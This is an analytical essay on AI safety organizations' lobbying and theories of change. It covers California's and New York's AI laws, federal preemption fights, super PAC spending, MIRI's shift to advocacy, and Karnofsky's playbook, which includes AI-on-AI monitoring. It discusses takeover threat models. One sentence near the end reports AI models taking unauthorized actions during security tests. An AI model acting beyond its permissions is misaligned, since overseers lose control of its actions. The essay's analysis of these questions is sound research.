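Sempere prefers a measure that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised. It credits each group with what it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Three groups can join in six orders, and the second to join always secures the law. Each group comes second in two of the six, so each gets a third of the credit. *Shapley values an introductory example* points out that the shares add up to the total, so nobody counts the same achievement twice. The ten indispensable organizations in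 the earlier example would each get 4 percentage points instead of claiming all 40.

The Shapley value is a sensible way to share credit after a campaign, but a poor guide to whether to join the next one. If a fourth group joined the three, it would earn a quarter of the credit even if the others were certain to succeed without it. Before joining, a group needs to know its chance of being decisive. In the three-group case, a group is decisive when exactly one of the other two delivers. The chance of that is 50 percent if each of the others is 50 percent likely to deliver, but 18 percent if each is 90 percent likely, although the group's Shapley value is a third in both cases. At 18 percent, the group's money might do more good in a hedge.

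*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley's measure as the right one for groups that cooperate, and warns that careless counterfactual reasoning can lead groups to overestimate or underestimate their contribution. But groups that cooperate don't need either measure if they plan together. They can compare the whole coalition's results with and without the third member, and send that member elsewhere if it adds little.

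### Tracing a cause

All of these measures require knowing what would have happened otherwise. For a real law, investigators often use process tracing, in which they break a claimed cause into steps and look for the evidence each step should have left.

Suppose a group says that its briefing led a legislator to add a clause to a bill. A draft that contained the clause before the legislator received the briefing would disprove the claim. A clause that repeats the briefing's unusual wording would strongly support it. If an investigator initially gives the claim a 20 percent chance, and such a match is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the chance rises to 71 percent. A general similarity in theme might be only one and a half times as likely, which would raise the chance to 27 percent.

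Process tracing works best when there are drafts, dated letters and candid participants. But advocates have reasons to exaggerate their part, and politicians rarely admit that a lobbyist changed their mind. Researchers can also establish that a group wrote a clause without showing that nobody else would have written a similar one.

### How often lobbying changes policy

Famous victories give a misleading idea of the odds. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem by sampling the issues lobbyists were working on. The researchers selected organizations at random from US lobbying records, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, and followed each issue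 for about four years.

After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27, so when change came it was usually large. The four-year rate of change, about 41 percent, overstates the influence that a campaign for a new federal law might have, because it counts every change no matter who caused it. On 22 of the issues, several sides sought competing changes, so some advocates of change lost even when policy changed.

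Money helped less than people usually assume. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The richer side won six of the seven where it defended existing policy, but only five of the twelve where it wanted change. One explanation, from Baumgartner's (2008) lecture slides *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, is that existing policy already reflects who has power, so wealthy groups have mostly obtained what their wealth could buy. Rich groups also tend to face rich opponents.

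The table gives the statistical model's estimated chances of success after two years, with other factors held at typical values.

| | Defending existing policy | Seeking change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in resources compared with opponents | 76% | 17% |
| Strong in resources compared with opponents | 94% | 32% |
| President's administration on the other side | 29% | 6% |
| President's administration not on the other side | 88% | 24% |

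The administration's position mattered more than money, though Baumgartner tells his students that these models don't work very well. After four years, having more resources no longer gave those seeking change an advantage.

These figures are a starting point for AI rather than a forecast, because they describe Congress and federal agencies a quarter of a century ago and leave out state legislatures, where AI campaigners have had their clearest successes. It is also unclear which row applies. In September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), President Trump still opposed regulation. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), his administration was in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. A campaigner would start from about 6 percent based on the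 first report, but from 24 percent or more based on the second.

### Keeping a plan ready for a crisis

Timing is important because long periods without change are followed by large changes. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) concludes from Baumgartner's results that lobbyists need patience, allies and readiness for rare opportunities. A Cato Institute review notes that the same pattern gives businesses a reason to keep lobbying through years of gridlock, since the occasional large change could be disastrous for them.

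The political scientist John Kingdon called these opportunities policy windows. In his account, a window opens when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. Campaigners can rarely produce the problem or the politics, but they can have the proposal ready. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers. The financial crisis came the next year, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010.

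Her proposal succeeded, but nobody keeps a list of the plans prepared for crises that never came. If having a plan ready would raise the chance of a treaty in a crisis by 10 percentage points, the gain in the earlier example would be 8. Preparing the plan would then beat the hedge's gain of 1.8 only if the chance of a crisis while the plan is still usable were more than 22.5 percent.

A crisis may also help someone else's plan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers that law enforcement had wanted for years. An AI disaster could speed up the race with China. Suppose a crisis is 30 percent likely, and the organization's warnings make both the treaty and a faster race 10 points more likely if one occurs. If the faster race is worth zero, the gain in a crisis falls from 8 to 6, and the expected gain falls from 2.4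 to 1.8, which is no better than the hedge.

Congress had something like a window for passing AI legislation in 2026, when members of both parties wanted to act after a series of incidents involving AI agents that summer. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a bill they had already written. But McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that the process might be slow, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Having proposals ready was not enough, as Congress still had not passed a law on advanced AI by early December.

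The proposals also competed with one another. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the policy window was wide open and that a weak law could close it for years. Organizations preparing for a policy window should therefore plan for rivals who claim to share their goals as well as for open opponents.

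### The pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The coalition consisted of the letter's signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000 and included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The leading companies were the main opponents, since they would have had to stop work.

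None of the labs announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but in the same answer he called the letter's approach misguided and gave no sign that it had changed his plans. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, launched his own AI company that July. Signers gave up very little by signing, so their signatures were weak evidence of what they would do.

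The letter probably did more to draw attention to the subject. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law called for a world summit on powerful AI. They cited the letter, disagreeing with some of its claims but endorsing its call for political attention. This is good evidence that the letter reached lawmakers, but much weaker evidence that it caused later steps, such as the British government's AI safety summit that November. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many people, and politicians might well have acted without the letter.

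### California and New York

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes. They would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and submit to audits, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode and the California arm of the Economic Security Project. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

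To win support, Wiener dropped a proposed agency and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and he narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Industry lobbying is a plausible cause of the veto, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Newsom heard from many opponents and shared their concern about holding back innovation. In his official explanation, though, he stressed a different objection, that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The decision was his alone, and he might have vetoed the bill even with half as much lobbying.

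After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener then expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raised concerns. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI and Meta did not, though they opposed it less strongly than they had SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after his veto.

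The causal chain here is unusually well documented. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group, whose report shaped the text of SB 53, which he then signed, so the failed campaign for SB 1047 was still valuable. But SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's audits and most of its liability, and leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The sponsors therefore have stronger evidence that they influenced the law than that they changed what companies do.

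New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wanted to stop developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for months before signing it in December. The agreed version resembled SB 53. It dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

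California's law, SB 53, probably made the RAISE Act both easier to sign and weaker. Hochul could point to rules that companies already had to follow, and her office presented the law as building on California's. Without SB 53, New York might have adopted a stronger law or none. The groups that backed both bills may have had less influence in New York than the signing of the RAISE Act suggests, because their success in California had probably already made Hochul more likely to sign.

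### The fight over state laws

While states wrote these laws, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors supported the moratorium because they wanted to avoid dozens of different sets of rules. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups, AI safety groups and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon.

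On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The fight had been closer than that margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had just agreed to a compromise, a five-year moratorium that exempted some laws, but she abandoned it a day later, saying that it did not adequately protect children and artists. The Republican leaders needed almost every Republican vote for the budget bill, which also passed on July 1, by 51 to 50. Once it was clear that the moratorium would fail, even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

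The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, so no single vote was decisive, but Blackburn may have decided the outcome the day before. Her explanation repeated the objections of child-safety groups, which supports their claim to have influenced her. But she also had her own reason to oppose the moratorium, because her state, Tennessee, had already passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. AI safety groups helped organize the opposition, though it is hard to identify a step at which the moratorium would have survived without them.

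The victory also had to be defended against further federal attempts to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating similar language, but Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then.

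In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the next attempt with a House draft. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains, and in exchange the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

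In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which still aimed for uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December 4, Trahan had revised it, and there were also two stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues observe that none of the three would override stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

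Campaigners against preemption can reasonably claim some credit for that shift. Trahan accepted preemption in June, faced immediate opposition and later dropped it, which fits their account. But the summer's incidents and the Democrats' victory in the November elections also came before the new bills. The change also reduced Republican support. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised FRONTIER Act, and only one of the three proposals has any Republican support.

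### Money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 seats.

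The largest fight tested whether supporting AI regulation could end a political career. Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City and lost. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries.

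Leading the Future could call that a success, although the side that spent less won and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry therefore did not gain an obvious ally, but it may have hoped to make other politicians more cautious about regulating AI. Sledge explains that the AI groups copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished its critics as well as rewarding its friends. But members of Congress introduced their strongest bills to regulate AI in the months after the primary.

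The general election went badly for the donors. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided.

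Tens of millions of dollars did not give either side control over who would write the rules. That agrees with Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that the side with more campaign contributions won about half the time. The losses don't prove that the money backfired, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress and most of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. They also don't show that Public First's money worked, since most Republicans backed by either network lost, as Stan reports.

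### Broad and narrow coalitions

The coalition against the moratorium was broad because its members had to agree only that states should remain free to pass AI laws. Unions, Republican governors and AI safety groups wanted very different laws, but they could work together without settling which dangers mattered most, and they gave up almost nothing by doing so.

A coalition that wants to create a law has to agree on its contents. In September 2026, AI safety groups joined consumer organizations, open-government campaigners and a conservative family-policy group in asking the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The moratorium's opponents had to agree on much less. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves out binding federal standards, so the coalition's members may soon have to decide whether meeting their other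 two demands is enough.

The coalition behind SB 53 was narrower, and its concessions went mainly to companies and the governor. Whether such concessions are worthwhile depends on how a weak law affects the chance of a strong one later. Suppose a strong law is worth 10 and has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a weak one is worth 4 and has a 40 percent chance. The weak law is then the better choice, with an expected gain of 1.6 instead of 1. But if passing it would rule out a strong law later, and a strong law would have a 20 percent chance in the next few years if nothing passes now, the two choices are equally good. If that later chance is higher than 20 percent, the coalition should hold out for the strong law.

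Hashim's warning about a weak federal bill depends on the belief that a weak law rules out a strong one. The state laws are slight evidence against that belief, because Congress was considering stronger rules little more than a year after California passed SB 53. A federal law might be different, particularly if it overrode state laws and left campaigners with nowhere else to seek stronger rules.

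Concessions also have to satisfy the person who can veto a bill. The amendments to SB 1047 mostly won over Anthropic, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He signed SB 53, which followed the advice of experts he had chosen. A campaign that starts by asking what the final decision maker could accept may need a smaller coalition than one that tries to satisfy every critic.

### Counting support

Campaigners have begun to measure support before it shows up in votes. By the summer of 2026, about 40 members of Congress (about 7 percent) had publicly discussed AI with general human abilities or the danger of losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Only around three of them had proposed legislation to address such dangers. The count is useful because it is public and repeatable, but a member who mentions a danger in a hearing may still vote against bills to reduce it.

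Other counts cover contact with decision makers. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, keeps a record of its briefings and asks legislators to sign a public statement. In Canada, a single campaigner assembled a cross-party group of signers, and parliamentary hearings followed.

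A count of meetings measures effort, a count of signatures measures stated support, and a hearing is one step toward a decision. Organizations tend to report whichever number is growing. They would learn more by tracking the same legislators from the first briefing to the final vote and comparing them with similar legislators whom nobody briefed. Even from a modest trial, in which it chose at random whom to brief first, a group would learn more about its influence than from another hundred signatures.

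*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. A politician who considered only this poll would vote to slow AI development.

Public concern about AI gives leverage over politicians when it could lose them votes, but voters may worry about AI and still choose candidates for other reasons. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaigns. If 5 percent of worried voters would change their vote over AI, they would make up about 3 percent of the electorate. That is enough to decide a close race, but only if the candidates disagree about AI, and the two leading candidates in the Bores primary didn't disagree much.

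Legislators also can't tell from a general wish for slower development which bill to support. Supporters of a treaty, a licensing system or a tax on data centers could all cite the same 64 percent. Voters can't make the leaders of Congress schedule a vote, and they can't stop a president from vetoing a bill.

Local fights over data centers had fewer of these obstacles. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. The buildings were nearby, the question was specific and the voters could decide it themselves. Their objections may have had more to do with electricity bills, water or noise than with losing control of AI, so safety groups can't assume these voters would support a treaty.

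### Blocking and creating

Most of the clear victories in this record came from blocking a proposal. Companies and their allies stopped SB 1047, and states, unions and safety groups stopped the moratorium. The laws that did pass, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were weaker than their sponsors first proposed. The pause letter did not lead to a pause, and none of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026.

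The findings of Baumgartner and colleagues would predict this. Defenders of existing policy almost always unite behind it, and they can block a new law by winning at any one stage, whether a committee, a vote or a governor's desk, while its supporters have to win at every stage. A safety organization that blocked preemption should not assume it would do as well campaigning for a treaty, even with the same staff and allies.

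Blocking also has a weakness, because opponents can try again. A coalition with a 90 percent chance of defeating each attempt to override state laws has only a 59 percent chance of defeating five in a row, if the attempts are independent. Laws are harder to undo once companies and officials have adapted to them, so one success at creating policy may outlast several at blocking it.

The value of blocking also depends on what it protects. When Congress removed the moratorium in July 2025, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law. The 99 to 1 vote preserved the states' ability to act, and California and New York enacted the two bills within six months. If they had done nothing, the vote would have left companies free to carry on as before.

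## Safety organizations' debates over their theories of change

Safety organizations took part in most of these campaigns, but they disagree about whether campaigning is the best use of their effort. Some prefer to do technical research or work inside AI companies. The choice depends heavily on how much influence an organization thinks it has, and MIRI's history shows what can happen when that estimate changes.

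### MIRI turns from research to politics

MIRI's founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. In 2017 it began an ambitious, engineering-heavy research program. Three years later, Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

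After spending about two years looking for a better plan, MIRI announced in its January 2024 strategy update that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the halt would have to last a very long time, until the world found a realistic way forward.

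MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AI with general human abilities was nine years away. Meanwhile, the public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on Time's website for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking his guests how likely they thought doom was.

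Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, didn't think a halt was likely. He wrote that policy efforts to achieve one seemed "very unlikely to save us," but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

That reasoning is incomplete, because the plan most likely to succeed isn't always the one an organization can help most. Suppose research has a 1 percent chance of success and a halt has a 2 percent chance. If MIRI's researchers could raise the first figure to 1.5 percent, and its campaigners could raise the second only to 2.1 percent, MIRI should stay with research. In a footnote to the update, a colleague of Bourgon's raised a similar objection, saying that research was MIRI's greater strength and that persuading company leaders and scientists would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, no government has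 agreed to a halt, and the state laws that passed mainly require disclosure. The colleague was roughly right about regulation, though nobody can observe what more research would have achieved.

Another reason MIRI turned to shaping was its pessimism about the default future. MIRI says its research leaders put the chance of human extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%". Under the earlier decision model, odds this bad justify shaping even with slight influence, unless a hedge could do much good. MIRI's main fallback, the off switch described earlier, is a step toward the same target. Its researchers Barnett and Scher consider every trajectory except a halt unacceptably risky.

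Soares applies the same logic to his own life. He hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*), and he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. If he is wrong, his decision not to hedge will leave him with less money in old age.

### What the campaign for a halt has achieved

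In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argued that politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken such laws into ineffective compromises. MIRI therefore decided to state its full view bluntly to politicians, their advisers and the public.

The largest product of this strategy was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025. MIRI's governance team also drafted a treaty for politicians who found the book convincing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications. MIRI expected to spend about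 $7.1 million in 2025 and about $8 million in 2026 (MIRI, 2025).

In 2026 MIRI called for the US government to lead a global halt, published six papers on governance and started a daily news service, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). The service also covers everyday subjects such as jobs and privacy, and MIRI hopes readers who come for those will take an interest in the longer-term danger. By October, MIRI had updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation on AI.

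It is hard to tell how much effect all this has had. MIRI says that its conversations with policymakers became more productive during 2025 and that several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking. But the members may have been speaking out of politeness, and MIRI has an incentive to report such comments to its donors. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a forum on the existential threat of AI, but he told the audience that the Senate had held no serious discussion of it.

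MIRI also had little way to check its own effectiveness. Its communications manager admitted in 2024 that it couldn't easily measure which channels worked, and at the end of 2025 it still planned to hire someone to do this. When a potential donor asked that year which past projects had succeeded, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, named the book and some early theoretical research. The employee called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee may be right, since good bets can fail, but could offer no comparison that would help an outsider judge the next bet.

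### A playbook in place of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offered a more hopeful view in 2023. He argued that people need a plan when they will fail unless several things go right, as when they start a company, but he didn't think AI was like that. Even if the safety community stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, he gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

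Karnofsky argued that the first AI systems with roughly human abilities might be easy to align. In early 2023, developers trained their leading models mostly to predict human text, with only a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Such a model might pick up human concepts, including the idea of doing what its supervisor intends. Simple safeguards, such as training one AI to look for signs of danger in another, might then be enough. Safe systems could come to outnumber unsafe ones and do much of the remaining safety research, or help produce evidence that persuaded governments to act. Karnofsky admitted that all this would take luck.

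He therefore proposed a playbook, a set of separate efforts that could each help even if the others went badly. The four he discussed were alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and security against model theft. A small success for standards would be a loose voluntary code that several leading companies adopted, making those that didn't look bad. A large success would be a government that hired the people who ran the code and turned it into law. He could describe a large success for each of the first three efforts, but thought security would mostly help by gaining time.

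This view makes modest work more valuable, because the same proportional improvement in the odds adds more to the chance of success when that chance isn't very small. If each of the four efforts raises the odds by a tenth, together they lift a 30 percent chance to about 38.6 percent, but a 1 percent chance only to about 1.5 percent. An optimist therefore has good reason to fund many small improvements, while a pessimist has to look for a much larger one.

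Karnofsky suspected that a preference for thinking over public relations led some people to believe that only a brilliant idea could save the world. MIRI turned to public communication that same year, which suggests that this preference wasn't the reason for its view.

Some of his hopes have since come true. Leading companies published safety frameworks, and California then passed a law requiring them to do so, much as he had imagined. But he also warned that a company could abandon a voluntary standard with few consequences, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

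Other developments were less encouraging. From 2024, developers relied much more on reinforcement learning that rewards models for completing long tasks, which Karnofsky had expected to make alignment harder. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Karnofsky had thought a careful company could avoid speeding up the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had.

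Karnofsky had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic. He disclosed in 2023 that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. His claim about what would happen if the safety community stopped growing remains untested, because the community gained a great deal of money and influence.

### What can wait for help from AI

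If AI systems will do much of the later safety work, people can leave some jobs to them. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought considered which ones. They argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less, so that governments would face new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships and competition for space resources in quick succession. They thought AI could help with many of these problems, but some would arrive before it could help, and some chances to solve them would disappear early.

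Work to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power can't be put off, because by the time it starts, the most capable AI systems might be working for that group. Agreements to share power may also be easier to reach now, while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

An organization could apply this argument with a simple calculation. Suppose a crisis plan is worth 20 if it is ready in time. Preparing it takes resources worth 10 today and will take resources worth 1 in two years, when AI can do most of the writing. Preparing it now gains 10, and waiting gains 19 if the crisis hasn't happened by then. Waiting is better unless the chance of an earlier crisis is above 47 percent. If the plan also requires training officials and passing a law, AI might reduce the resources needed only to 6. Waiting would then gain at most 14, and a 29 percent chance of an early crisis would justify starting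 now.

A safety organization could therefore leave some drafting and analysis for future AI systems and start now on relationships, training and legislation. But this works only if it can trust those systems. Someone who shares MIRI's view of alignment would not want to rely on advice from a system that might be misaligned.

### How far practitioners disagree

The disagreement extends beyond MIRI and Karnofsky. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, describes 17 interviews he conducted with AI safety experts for the research organization FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked each a standard list of questions, with room for discussion, about how AI could cause a catastrophe, how people might prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. He chose people with varied opinions and backgrounds, though partly according to whom he could reach. Several respondents criticized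 MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

The table shows how many respondents took each side on some of the main issues. Not every issue came up in every interview, so the numbers are minimums.

| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI could take over the world | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Studying the inner workings of AI models is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
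| Developers should slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

McLean found more disagreement than he expected. Four respondents thought some campaigners put people off with extreme or strange views, while David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the field was too afraid of dramatic language. Nine respondents complained that the field relied too much on abstract arguments. The sample is too small and informal to show how common any opinion was, but the respondents all took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and still disagreed about what would cause one and what to do about it.

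Richard Ngo didn't want to give a detailed theory of change. He told McLean that he could make one up, but that better understanding helps in ways nobody can predict. The history of science offers some support for this view. But an organization working on this basis has no obvious way to notice that its research isn't helping.

A newer survey suggests that leaders in the field want to put more into politics. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction and similar risks, surveyed those who planned to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent.

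When respondents were asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, they favored advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only about 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 areas. Those who expected AI with general human abilities by 2032 leaned toward spending more on addressing the danger of a misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less.

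This doesn't prove the field has changed its mind, because McLean spoke to different people and asked different questions. Critics of the newer survey also pointed out that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle. And someone who wants less spending on technical research may simply think it already has enough funding.

### Working with AI companies or against them

Daniel Filan, one of McLean's respondents, distinguished between an "inside game," in which safety advocates join or advise AI companies, and an "outside game," in which they put pressure on them. He thought AI safety advocates mostly played the inside game, while environmentalists mostly protested against oil companies. He found it hard to say which works better.

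Karnofsky's case for the inside game is that most people building AI don't share his worries, so they will carry on whether or not safety advocates join them. A careful company could pay for safety research, develop practices that its rivals copy and give safety-minded people experience they could later use in government. This theory would be wrong if such a company became rich and influential but behaved just like its rivals when competition increased. Karnofsky recognized that this would be hard to judge from outside. Until AI becomes dangerous enough to kill everyone, a company can always say it has to move fast now to have influence later.

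Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

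Supporters of working inside AI companies can answer the charge of capture by noting that Hubinger said this publicly while working for Anthropic. They can also point out that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models during security tests. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Safety staff can evidently speak openly and sometimes slow development, but they haven't stopped the race to build more powerful models.

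Three of McLean's respondents thought the AI safety field was too close to the AI companies. They worried that wanting their own company to win would impair employees' judgment, and that contracts limited what people could say about former employers, in some cases for life. Adam Gleave recommended more independent critics, for example in universities.

Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, told McLean that people in AI safety overestimate their ability to steer events through private deals. Her example was their role in founding OpenAI and Anthropic, which were supposed to build AI safely and voluntarily. She would instead tell the public that a few companies are exposing everyone to a risk from which those companies would gain the most, and rely on voters to pressure governments. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While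 We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot.

The campaigners' theory would be in doubt if the public became worried, politicians heard the full message and governments still set no limits. It would also fail if campaigning made AI a partisan issue on which neither side could pass a law. Elmore accepts the risk of partisanship because she thinks the benefits of reaching the public are larger. The first scenario has partly happened, since the public is worried and Congress has yet to act. Campaigners can reasonably reply that laws often follow public opinion by years, but their theory would be easier to test if they said how many years they would allow.

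Campaigners also face the objection that politicians will ignore them. MIRI's communications manager expected some people to stop inviting MIRI to meetings, but thought its reputation for honesty would survive. She also argued that a milder message wouldn't persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as a halt.

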